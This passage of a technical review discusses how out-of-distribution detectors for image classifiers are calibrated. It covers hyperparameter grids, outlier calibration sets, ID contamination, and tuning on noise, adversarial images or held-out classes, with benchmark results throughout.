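| VRA | 20 | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.80 | 41.40 |
| Kim and colleagues' detector | 80 | 0.90, 3 | 0.95, 12 | 82.92 |
| LAPS | 108 | 2.0, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.5, 0.0, 1.0 | 80.25 |

VRA does worse than chance on ViT-B/16 because of its search grid. The lowest value on the grid for its lower bound is the median, so every setting zeroes at least half of the activations. That may suit a ResNet, whose activations are never negative, but ViT-B/16 has many negative activations that carry information. Without the lower bound, VRA is identical to ReAct, and it would have scored 78.71% with the upper bound of 0.90 that was already on the grid. The search would almost certainly have picked that setting if the grid had included the option of no lower bound. The 37-point difference between VRA and ReAct therefore comes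 from the grid rather than from the methods themselves.

When a search selects a value at the edge of its grid, the best value may lie outside the grid. For ReAct, the search picked the lowest of the three percentiles on six of the ten networks. For Kim and colleagues' own detector, it picked the maximum penalty weight of 12 on four networks. A wider grid might have improved both detectors.

Giving every method the same number of settings wouldn't solve this, because ten values may cover one hyperparameter well, but ten combinations are very few for three. A better rule might be to widen any grid whose best value lies at an edge, using only the validation images. With a shared set, trying more settings gives a method no built-in advantage, because the test datasets aren't used to choose among them. A larger search can even hurt if it fits quirks of the calibration outliers.

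Computation time is rarely a good reason to use a small grid with detectors of this kind. ReAct, SCALE, VRA and LAPS only alter the penultimate features, so the network needs to run only once per validation image, and trying 3 or 108 settings then takes little extra work. ODIN takes more computation because it changes the image itself.

The imbalance is harder to avoid when a method trains the classifier. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose DAL, a variant of Outlier Exposure that trains on worst-case alterations of the outliers. They searched over five hyperparameters, with 6,000 possible combinations of the listed values. Each combination takes 50 epochs of training, so they probably didn't try them all. For the competing methods, they kept the suggested settings from the original papers. On CIFAR-10, DAL's average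 FPR95 was 2.68%, against 2.81% for the closest competitor. Such a small lead could easily come from the extra search. DAL's five-point lead on CIFAR-100 is more convincing.

If a method's inventors chose its default settings by looking at SVHN or LSUN scores, a later paper that uses those defaults and tests on the same dataset is also using settings tuned on its test data.

### The same classifier, and no second look

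A detector's score also depends on the network it runs on. In Meinke and Hein's comparison, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and the maximum softmax probability all used an 18-layer ResNet, which misclassified 5.6% of CIFAR-10 test images. Two other methods used VGG and misclassified 11.7%. One of them trains an image generator alongside the classifier, and Meinke and Hein could not get it to work on a ResNet with acceptable accuracy. The other averages several passes with random units switched off, and it was unclear where to put this step in a ResNet. These are good reasons to use VGG, but the two methods' low scores may partly reflect the weaker network, since Zhang and colleagues note that OOD detection performance often correlates with classification accuracy.

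A test dataset also stops being unseen once its scores influence a decision, such as when a researcher freezes the settings, sees a poor result on one dataset and goes back to change the grid. Less obviously, test data may have influenced the form of Kim and colleagues' score. They selected their two hyperparameters on validation images only, but the plots that motivate their detector show how its components behave on the five test datasets. Drawing such plots from the calibration outliers would be cleaner.

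### What a paper has to report

To check a calibration, readers need to know which calibration images the researchers used, how they removed ID classes from them, which grid of values they searched for each method, which measure they used to choose among those values, and which values they chose for each classifier. Readers also need to know which ID images the researchers used to set the threshold. Without the published grids, a reader would see only that VRA fails on ViT-B/16 and might blame the method.

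Meinke and Hein name the collection but don't report the size of the calibration subset, the grids, the selection measure or the selected values. They published their code, but a reader shouldn't have to reconstruct the protocol from it. The omissions matter most for the Mahalanobis detector, which is very sensitive to the unreported step size.

Kim and colleagues report nearly everything on this list, but their CIFAR results come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the selected values or the scores would change with retraining. Zhang and colleagues train three networks for each CIFAR benchmark and report the spread.

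### Training on the shared set is different from tuning on it

The main objection to Meinke and Hein's comparison is that the shared set, Tiny Images, helps some methods far more than others. ODIN uses it to choose two numbers, and the one-layer Mahalanobis detector they tested uses it to choose only a step size. Three other methods train on it, including Outlier Exposure and ACET. ACET extends Outlier Exposure to a neighbourhood around each outlier by searching for the nearby image on which the classifier is most confident and training on that image.

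The third is Meinke and Hein's own method, CCU. It fits one density model to the ID images, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and another to the outliers, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and uses them to correct the classifier's probabilities $p_{\text{cls}}(y\mid x)$. With $M$ classes and equal weight on the two models,

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{cls}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

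The classifier's probabilities hardly change where the ID density dominates, but every class gets a probability close to $1/M$ where the outlier density dominates. The outlier model consists of 100 Gaussians, which training fits along with the classifier. Their centres alone contain 307,200 numbers for CIFAR-sized images.

The three methods train on one outlier for every ID image, or five million outliers over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. ODIN's calibration in the example above uses 1,000. Outlier Exposure and CCU had the best results in Meinke and Hein's comparison, but a sceptic could attribute those results to the outlier images.

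One reply is that every method had access to the same images. If a company has millions of outliers and is willing to train its own classifier, it wants the method that makes the best use of them. It has no reason to handicap Outlier Exposure just because ODIN can't learn more from the data. Training on the shared set also isn't always an advantage. Meinke and Hein trained one version of ACET with Tiny Images and another with uniform noise and a different kind of neighbourhood. Averaged over their six OOD datasets, the Tiny Images version was 3.4 AUROC points better for CIFAR-10 but 2.6 points worse for CIFAR-100.

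The reply doesn't help someone who can't retrain their classifier. That person needs to compare ODIN with the other post-hoc detectors, and the results for Outlier Exposure are irrelevant to them. Equal access also doesn't separate the quality of a method from the value of its data.

That value depends on which outliers come later. Wang and colleagues derive a bound for classifiers trained on outliers. Let $R_{\text{ID}}$ be the expected loss on ID images, $R_{\text{shared}}$ the loss on outliers from the shared set, and $\beta$ the weight on outliers. Under certain assumptions, the trained classifier's total loss on ID images and unseen outliers is, with high probability, at most

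$$\min_{w}\big(R_{\text{ID}}(w) + \beta R_{\text{shared}}(w)\big) + \beta L\,W(\text{unseen},\text{shared}) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change between similar images, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of ID images and outliers in training. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the shared outliers would have to move to match the unseen ones. More training outliers shrink the last term but don't change $W$. Because this is only an upper bound, a large $W$ weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that detection will fail.

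Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For CIFAR-100, they trained Outlier Exposure on 597 ImageNet classes that resemble TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test datasets. Outlier Exposure reached 88.30% AUROC on the near-OOD group, about 7 points above the best post-hoc detector. On the far-OOD group, which includes digits and textures, it reached 81.41%, below the best post-hoc detector's 82.92%.

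Putting methods trained with and without outliers in separate tables answers most of the objection. Wang and colleagues divide their results this way. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the worst of the six methods that trained on Tiny Images had a lower average FPR95 than the best of the eight that did not. A single ranking would therefore mostly show which methods trained on outliers. Separate tables let readers compare methods that had similar data.

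Zhang and colleagues also use separate groups, with the 597 classes only for training and the 20 TinyImageNet classes only for choosing settings. A post-hoc detector and a trained one can then share validation images that were not used in training.

Two groups may still be too few. Wang and colleagues label one of theirs "Using ID data only", but it includes ASH, whose percentile someone had to choose, possibly using outliers. A separate column could show how many outliers were used in tuning each method. Methods from the two groups can also be combined. Wang and colleagues found further gains when they used their outlier-trained classifier with other detection scores, so someone with enough outliers can train on some and calibrate a post-hoc detector on the rest.

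## Choosing the calibration set

Meinke and Hein drew their shared outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, for years the usual source of outliers for CIFAR classifiers. The choice of set determines which kinds of outliers influence the detectors' settings, and a poor set can result in bad settings for every method in a comparison.

### 80 Million Tiny Images and its replacements

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman presented the collection in 2008. Their software searched image search engines for tens of thousands of English nouns, downloaded the results and shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture's label was the noun used to find it.

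Nobody can list in advance everything a deployed classifier will see, so Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich wanted outliers for Outlier Exposure that could represent images in general. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) describe such a set as a proxy for the distribution of all natural images in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Tiny Images also had the same format as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are both subsets of it. The outliers therefore had the same size and much the same processing as the in-distribution images, so a detector had to tell them apart by content.

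The common origin has a drawback because the collection contains the ID data. Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded CIFAR images when they used it, but other photographs of cats and trucks remain, and a CIFAR-10 classifier should accept those.

In 2020 Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu drew attention to offensive images in the collection. Its creators withdrew it, explaining that it was too large and its images too small to clean reliably by hand. Some researchers still use a subset of 300,000 images that Hendrycks released with the Outlier Exposure code. He had removed images of the CIFAR classes, images of the scenes in LSUN and Places (another scene collection), and images with divisive labels.

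Bitterwolf and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no good replacement for Tiny Images was yet established. They used OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, and shrank the images to CIFAR's size. This let them use Tiny Images as a test dataset, and it meant that CIFAR-100, another of their test datasets, no longer came from the same collection as the shared outliers. With either collection, their main finding was that methods that train on outliers differ little from each other when they train in the same way.

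They also calibrated the Mahalanobis detector, including its layer weights, on OpenImages and got step sizes of 0.0014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 detector's FPR95 averaged 36.68% over seven test datasets, against 53.01% for the maximum softmax probability. Much of that lead comes from two noise datasets, which the Mahalanobis detector rejected completely. On the other five datasets it averaged 51.3%, against 57.5%, and on photographs of faces it did worse, at 80.71% against 76.00%. The two detectors used different networks, so the smaller gaps may have nothing to do with calibration. But calibrating on the nine million varied photographs in OpenImages evidently did not produce settings that work well on every kind of outlier.

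### What the outliers should look like

A short formula explains why variety matters. Suppose a calibration set contains several kinds of outliers, where kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the set, and let $A_k(\theta)$ be the AUROC on that kind with settings $\theta$. AUROC is an average over pairs of an ID image and an outlier, so the AUROC on the whole set is

$$A(\theta) = \sum_k w_k A_k(\theta).$$

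Calibrating by AUROC selects the settings with the highest average AUROC across the kinds of outlier in the set, weighted by each kind's share of the set. If one kind makes up most of the set, it largely determines which settings are selected, while kinds missing from the set have no influence.

In the earlier example of the invented detector A, with three settings and three datasets, the mix of calibration outliers determines which setting is chosen. If half the outliers resemble dataset 1 and half resemble dataset 2, setting 2 has the highest average, 89.0. If a third resemble dataset 3, setting 3 has the highest average, and it is also the best setting over all three datasets.

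Bitterwolf and colleagues agree with Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that training outliers should be mostly natural images, varied in content and numerous. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, it did so perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other outlier datasets was 45.9%, slightly worse than chance. Calibrating on noise carries the same kind of risk, though it should do less damage than training on noise.

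The number of images matters less for calibration than for training. Liang and colleagues found that about 1,000 images were enough to tune ODIN's two settings. A varied set may need more, because a kind of outlier that makes up 1% of the set will appear only about ten times in a sample of 1,000.

Bitterwolf and colleagues add that the outliers should not differ from the ID images in easily detected details. Zhang and colleagues excluded the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that Liang and colleagues had used, because obvious artefacts in those images make detection trivial. In a calibration set, such artefacts can favour a setting that reacts to them. They can also push the scores of all settings close to 100%, which hides the difference between good and bad settings.

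A similar problem arises when someone trains a network on some outliers and calibrates it on others from the same collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra output, called a background class, for pictures from OpenImages. Two natural scores for such a classifier are 1 minus the probability of the background class and the highest probability among the ordinary classes. The table shows their AUROC in percent.

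| Classifier and outliers | 1 minus background class | Highest ordinary class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, held-out OpenImages | 99.97 | 99.73 |
| CIFAR-10, seven other datasets | 95.02 | 97.22 |
| CIFAR-100, held-out OpenImages | 99.93 | 99.64 |
| CIFAR-100, six other datasets | 88.41 | 90.47 |

Calibrating on the held-out OpenImages pictures would select the first score for both classifiers, although the second score is about two points better on the other datasets. The networks had already learned to recognise OpenImages pictures, so results on more of them are a poor guide to results on unfamiliar outliers. A post-hoc detector on an ordinary classifier avoids this problem because the network was not trained on the calibration outliers.

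### OpenOOD's calibration images

Most recent comparisons take their calibration images from OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It uses TinyImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet classifiers. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 OpenImages pictures that human labellers judged to be outliers for ImageNet.

| ID data | Calibration outliers | Test dataset from the same source | Other test datasets |
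|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 images from TinyImageNet | Rest of TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same 1,000 images | Rest of TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet (200 or 1,000 classes) | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | Rest of OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, Places365 contains scenes, and iNaturalist, as used in this benchmark, contains plants. SSB-hard and NINCO are the two "near-OOD" sets for ImageNet, which are the hardest for detectors. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlap with CIFAR.

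They require that the calibration outliers and the test outliers have no classes in common. For most of the datasets in the table, calibration therefore uses no information about the test outliers. The exceptions are the datasets in the third column, whose images come from the same source as the calibration outliers and so share any quirks of preparation.

The overlap is probably greater for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues describe how they split TinyImageNet by class, but for OpenImage-O they say only that they picked 1,763 images. That is a tenth of the collection, which suggests a random sample. If so, the calibration and test images show the same kinds of things, and for OpenImage-O the procedure is much like per-test tuning.

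*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* follows the same protocol, stating the rule about disjoint classes and using the same calibration images. It calls the resulting test evaluations strictly unbiased, which is too strong for the test datasets in the third column. A stricter rule would require calibration and test outliers to come from different collections.

A reader can check how much this matters by leaving out the related test dataset, TinyImageNet. The same paper proposes FOLD, a detector with one setting. On CIFAR-10, FOLD averages 92.46% AUROC over the six test datasets, against 92.19% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Without TinyImageNet, the averages are 92.59% and 92.32%, so FOLD's lead is still 0.27 points. The overlap seems to make no difference to the comparison between these two detectors, which have one setting each. It could matter more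 for a detector with many settings, which can adapt more closely to the source.

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) used OpenOOD's calibration images for a smaller decision. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, they compared four ways of training a classifier. For two of these, they used the images to choose between the maximum softmax probability and a score based on the entropy of all the probabilities. Choosing between only two options leaves little room to overfit to TinyImageNet.

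### ID objects among the outliers

A calibration set should also contain no objects from the ID classes. This is hard for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of 12 outlier datasets that researchers had used with ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. In three of the datasets, more than half of the images were ID.

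An outlier dataset can contain ID images in two ways. Sometimes a whole class in the dataset belongs to an ID class, as with hayfields, since ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the class is an outlier but a picture in it contains an ID object, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among pictures of striped textures. Filtering by class name catches only the first type. Zhang and colleagues used such a filter to remove 203 of 800 ImageNet classes from their training outliers for CIFAR.

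The effect on a measured AUROC follows from the weighted average above, with the ID images as one of the kinds. Let $p$ be their share of the outlier set, $A(\theta)$ the AUROC on the true outliers, and $B(\theta)$ the probability that an ordinary ID image scores higher than one of the ID images hidden among the outliers. Then

$$A_{\text{measured}}(\theta) = (1-p)\,A(\theta) + p\,B(\theta).$$

If the detector scores the hidden ID images like any other ID images, $B$ is 50%, and even a perfect detector scores only $1 - p/2$. Contamination then lowers every score but doesn't change the order of the settings on average, because a true difference of one point shrinks to $1-p$ points. Sampling noise can hide these smaller differences more easily.

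The order can change when $B$ depends on the setting. Suppose setting 1 is truly better than setting 2. Setting 2 will still measure better if

$$B(\theta_2) - B(\theta_1) > \frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(A(\theta_1) - A(\theta_2)\big).$$

The next table gives the ID shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in six of the datasets, and the two quantities that follow from them. The last column gives the difference in $B$, in points, that cancels a true lead of one point.

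| Outlier dataset | ID images (%) | Highest AUROC if $B$ is 50% (%) | Points of $B$ per point of true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 98.8 | 39.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 97.6 | 19.4 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 87.2 | 2.9 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 | 1.4 |
| Species | 57.0 | 71.5 | 0.8 |
| Places | 59.5 | 70.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose setting 1 has an $A$ of 90% and a $B$ of 55%, and setting 2 has an $A$ of 88% and a $B$ of 65%. On OpenImage-O they would score 88.3% and 86.9%, so calibrating there would correctly select setting 1. On SSB-hard they would score 75.4% and 78.4%, so calibrating there would select setting 2 instead.

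Differences in $B$ are likely because many of the hidden objects are small or partly covered. A setting that helps the detector recognise them lowers $B$ towards 50%, because accepting them counts against the detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues show the same effect with two networks. In a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background, a vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, with enough confidence for the detector to accept the picture. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the picture was counted as a correctly detected outlier.

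They also measured how much cleaning changes FPR95 for a vision transformer. On Species, a collection of photographs of living things, FPR95 fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector and 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points, respectively. Contamination therefore distorts the comparison between these detectors as well as their individual scores.

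OpenImage-O is a good calibration set in this respect, as it is one of the cleanest sets in the survey. Only 4.9% of its images are ID, and a setting would have to be very unusual for them to change the choice. Contamination in OpenOOD is more serious in the test sets SSB-hard and Textures. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* reports an AUROC of about 73% for ReAct on SSB-hard, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Since 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard are ID, this would correspond to about 89% on the true outliers if $B$ is 50%, or 82% if $B$ is 60%. ID images labeled as outliers may account for much of the dataset's apparent difficulty.

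Someone who wants to know whether the main subject of a photograph is familiar might object to the strict definition, because they may not care about a plate in the background. Judging each image only by its main subject would lower the shares in the table, but the hayfields would still be a problem.

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that only people can clean a challenging outlier set, because an automatic filter would need the detector that the set is meant to test. They inspected every image in their own set, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. A calibration set can be much smaller. OpenOOD's 1,763 images probably include around 86 with ID objects, and one careful person could find most of those in a few days.

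### More than one calibration set

Even a clean and varied set favours some settings over others. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* tunes several recent detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD to measure this effect. For each test dataset, it plots the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 over the tuning sets, for a DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet. The spread is large enough that the detectors' ranking can depend on the tuning set.

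Part of that spread may be avoidable. The paper lists TinyImageNet, MNIST and SVHN as typical tuning sets for CIFAR, and all three are also test datasets in OpenOOD. Any results from tuning and testing on the same dataset will be unusually good and will widen the spread. But ODIN's results also varied with the tuning set in Liang and colleagues' own experiment.

Detectors with more settings appear to be more sensitive to the choice of calibration set. PLF, which has seven settings, had an average AUROC of 95.27% on the far-OOD datasets for ImageNet with 1,000 classes after calibration on OpenImage-O. It fell to 91.90% when the same researchers calibrated it on ImageNet classes held out of training. ASH, which has one setting, went from 95.74% to 95.26%. ReAct rose from fourth to second place among the five detectors they tested, although its score fell by a point. OpenImage-O is one of the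 three test datasets behind these averages, which may have raised PLF's score when it was calibrated on that dataset.

A shared calibration set makes a comparison consistent, but the ranking may hold only for that set. Repeating the calibration on several sets shows whether the ranking changes. The invented example below gives the average FPR95 of two detectors on the same test datasets.

| Calibrated on | Detector A (%) | Detector B (%) |
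|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 40 | 44 |
| Set 2 | 42 | 45 |
| Set 3 | 55 | 46 |

A paper that used only set 1 would report that A is better by four points. Across all three sets, A is better twice, but B has a slightly better average and never goes above 46%. Someone who knows that their outliers will resemble set 1 or set 2 should choose A. Someone who doesn't know might prefer B, since a bad choice of calibration set harms its results so little.

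Detectors should be compared set by set, because two detectors can each vary by ten points across the sets while one stays ahead on every set, and separate error bars would hide this. The standard deviation over three or four sets only roughly describes the spread. It also doesn't give a confidence interval for the next dataset, because researchers pick these sets for their availability and not as a random sample of possible outliers.

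Extra calibration sets add little computation for post-hoc detectors, because the network stays the same and the ID images need scoring only once for each setting. It is harder to find sets that are clean and come from different sources than the test datasets. Researchers also have to fix the list of sets in advance and report the results for all of them.

Anyone who deploys a detector still needs a single setting. They can choose it by pooling the outlier sets, taking the same number of images from each so that a large set doesn't dominate. The AUROC on the pooled set is then the mean of the AUROCs on the separate sets, so they select the setting with the highest mean.

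## Calibrating when no outlier set is given

Pooling outlier sets is only possible when several are available. Mondal and colleagues point out in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that outliers can be expensive or impractical to collect, and that the data may be sensitive. A hospital, for instance, can't collect examples of every artefact that might appear in its scans.

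Someone without an outlier set can generate artificial outliers, treat some of the classifier's own classes as outliers, choose the settings from ID data alone, or use a detector that has no settings.

### Random noise

The simplest substitute for a shared outlier set is a set of images with random pixel values. ReAct and VRA were both tuned on such images for ImageNet.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) still tune on noise images in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each class's training features. Its settings are the number of classes to include, an exponent that controls how much the most likely classes count, and whether to apply a correction based on the whole training set. They drew every pixel of the noise images from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, mixed these images with ID images,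 and kept the combination of settings with the highest AUROC out of 32. They also tuned seven competing detectors on noise.

Pasarkar and Dieng's own detector lost little when they calibrated it on noise. On a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, the settings chosen on noise gave an average AUROC of 88.79%. Fixing the number of classes at 10 and choosing the other settings on noise raised the average to 88.94%. That 0.15-point gain was the largest from any number of classes they tested on their three ImageNet networks. SCALE also did about as well with noise as with real outliers. On ViT-B/16, it averaged 68.58% when Pasarkar and Dieng calibrated it on noise and 68.31% when Kim and colleagues calibrated it on OpenImage-O.

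Noise looks nothing like a photograph, so many detector settings may separate the two almost perfectly. The validation scores then can't show which setting is best for harder outliers. Pasarkar and Dieng acknowledge that noise may not represent the inputs a deployed detector will receive. Mondal and colleagues tried standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128 around a mean pixel value of 128 and found that the results varied considerably with the noise level.

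Tuning a detector on noise can work badly. The PLF detector passes each feature through a function made of three straight segments, with seven settings for their positions and slopes. When tuned on noise for a CIFAR-100 classifier, it had an AUROC of 51.75% against the handwritten digits of MNIST, barely better than chance. With settings chosen on held-out classes, a method described below, it reached 78.71%.

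### Adversarial images

Another way to make outliers is to alter ID images so that the classifier does worse on them, as Lee and colleagues did in their second comparison in 2018. Mondal and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $y$ is the correct class. This resembles ODIN's input step but usually works in the opposite direction. ODIN makes the classifier more confident in its prediction, while this step makes the correct class less likely.

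Adversarial images keep the shapes and most of the textures of real photographs, so they should be harder to detect than noise. But an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so settings that reject it may be responding to the alteration, which images of house numbers and scenes don't have.

The size of the alteration also has to be chosen, and Techapanurak and colleagues objected in 2019 that Lee and colleagues had not discussed how. Mondal and colleagues tried values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1.

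### Classes held out of training

Mondal and colleagues' own method takes its outliers from the training data. If someone removes cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and trains a new network on the other eight classes, those two classes are outliers for that network. They come from the same collection as the ID images, so the detector can't recognise them by differences in resizing or compression. Mondal and colleagues expect these outliers to be hard to detect, and hope that settings that work on them will also work on easier ones.

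The full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a number $M$ of classes to leave out. Pick $M$ classes at random and train a new network, with the same architecture as the original, on the remaining classes. Repeat this for $N$ random choices of classes.
2. For each new network, draw $S$ validation sets with equal numbers of images from the kept and the left-out classes.
3. Search for the settings $\theta$ with the highest average AUROC,

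$$\bar{A}_M(\theta) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} A_{ij}(\theta),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the AUROC of the detector on network $i$ and validation set $j$.

4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for several values of $M$. Draw fresh validation sets, compute the average again with the settings found for each $M$, and keep the $M$ with the highest value.
5. Use the settings found for that $M$ on the original classifier, which has learned all the classes.

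Averaging over random choices matters because some choices are harder than others. Cats are difficult outliers if the network is still trained on dogs, while frogs may be easy. The value of $M$ is a compromise, because leaving out few classes gives outliers with little variety, while leaving out many makes the new networks differ too much from the original.

The fresh images in step 4 guard against settings that happened to suit particular images, but not against settings that suit the left-out classes or the networks, which stay the same. The step also compares AUROCs from different problems. If the outliers at $M=10$ are easier to detect than those at $M=30$, $M=10$ can get a higher AUROC with worse settings.

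This may have happened on ImageNet-200, the 200-class version of ImageNet. The procedure chose $M=10$ for ASH and PLF, which gave both detectors their lowest test average of the four values tried, about 0.9 points below the best. Mondal and colleagues choose the noise level and the size of the adversarial alteration in the same way, so those methods have the same problem.

Using a classifier's own classes as outliers is an older idea. Techapanurak and colleagues describe a 2018 detector that trains several networks, each with different classes left out, and runs all of them on every image. Its step size and temperature were still chosen using iSUN images.

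### Results by number of settings

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors with each of the three methods. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over six test datasets for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and over five for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The version of VRA they tested has three settings.

| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, adversarial | CIFAR-100, held-out classes | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, adversarial | ImageNet, held-out classes |
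|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

For VRA and PLF, held-out classes gave the best average on both benchmarks. For the detectors with one setting, no method was best throughout.

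On CIFAR-100, VRA and PLF scored 12 to 13 points lower when calibrated on noise than on held-out classes. Calibrating on adversarial images brought them within two points of held-out classes, without any retraining. On ImageNet-200, however, PLF averaged only 80.3% with adversarial images, compared with 87.1% with held-out classes.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, the nearest-neighbour detector's results barely change with the choice of tuning data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its AUROC was 89.55% when tuned on noise, 89.55% on adversarial images and 89.60% on held-out classes. But even a detector with only one setting can be tuned badly. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, tuning on noise lowered its AUROC by 11 points on average. With the iNaturalist plants as the outliers, it reached 63.79% when tuned on noise, compared with 85.99% when tuned on held-out classes.

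PLF's advantage from held-out classes also varies by benchmark. Of the three methods, held-out classes gave PLF the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons on the CIFAR benchmarks and in all five on ImageNet-200, but in only three of five with the ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. Noise was slightly better on OpenImage-O and five points better on Textures, perhaps because texture images resemble noise more than photographs of objects do.

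### Held-out classes against real outliers

Mondal and colleagues also compared held-out classes with OpenOOD's calibration images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, switching from the TinyImageNet images to held-out classes lowered PLF's average AUROC on the two near-OOD datasets from 89.74% to 86.75%. ASH's average rose from 75.27% to 77.99%, and ReAct's from 87.11% to 87.53%.

The pattern is clearer on ImageNet. With both 200 and 1,000 classes, all five detectors did worse on the far-OOD datasets when tuned on held-out classes, by 0.25 to 3.4 points. On the near-OOD datasets, tuning on held-out classes did better in eight of the ten comparisons, although most of the gains were well under a point. This is plausible because a held-out ImageNet class resembles a near-OOD dataset much more than a far-OOD one such as textures.

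Part of this comparison unfairly favored the given outliers, because OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet also supply test images. The losses from using held-out classes instead might be smaller if the given outliers came from an unrelated collection.

### The cost of retraining

The method needs many extra networks. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues used 50, with ten random choices for each of five values of $M$. They used 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200, and 30 per architecture for the full ImageNet.

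*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, by Lee and Kang, reports training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in 8 minutes and a large Wide ResNet in 57, both on one RTX 4090 graphics card. At those speeds, training 80 networks would take about 11 hours for the 18-layer ResNet and 76 for the Wide ResNet, or somewhat less because each of the 80 sees fewer classes.

One set of networks can serve every post-hoc detector, so adding detectors doesn't require training more networks. But each new classifier needs its own set. Someone who has downloaded a trained classifier may not have its training data or know how it was trained, and then can't use the method. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and warn that the retraining could take a lot of computation for language models and for models that label every pixel.

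### A less favourable test

Lee and Kang used held-out classes to tune a detector with a single constant. Its score combines the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all the class means, and the constant sets the weight of the variance. On CIFAR-100, the tuned score did worse than their own untuned score, which uses the same two quantities. The chosen constant also differed by a factor of ten between class splits.

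The poor result against the untuned score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a constant picked on real TinyImageNet outliers also did slightly worse than the untuned score on CIFAR-100 (80.74% against 80.84%). The untuned score may be hard to beat by choosing this constant, whatever the calibration data.

The tenfold swing is more worrying. Mondal and colleagues average over splits to even out such differences, but an average over ten splits is less reliable when the results vary that much between splits.

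Retraining may cause part of the swing. Lee and Kang compared two public ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. The best constant on OpenImage-O was 0.0761 for one and 0.0073 for the other, because the spread of the distances differed. A constant that suits a retrained network may therefore not suit the original. Percentiles should carry over better, because one can recompute them from each network's activations. ASH's setting is a percentile, and Mondal and colleagues also use percentiles for some VRA and PLF settings.

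The two papers' findings are compatible. Mondal and colleagues found that, for two detectors with several settings, calibrating on held-out classes usually worked better than calibrating on noise or adversarial images. Lee and Kang tested a different detector on one benchmark and compared tuning with no tuning.

### Choosing settings on ID data alone

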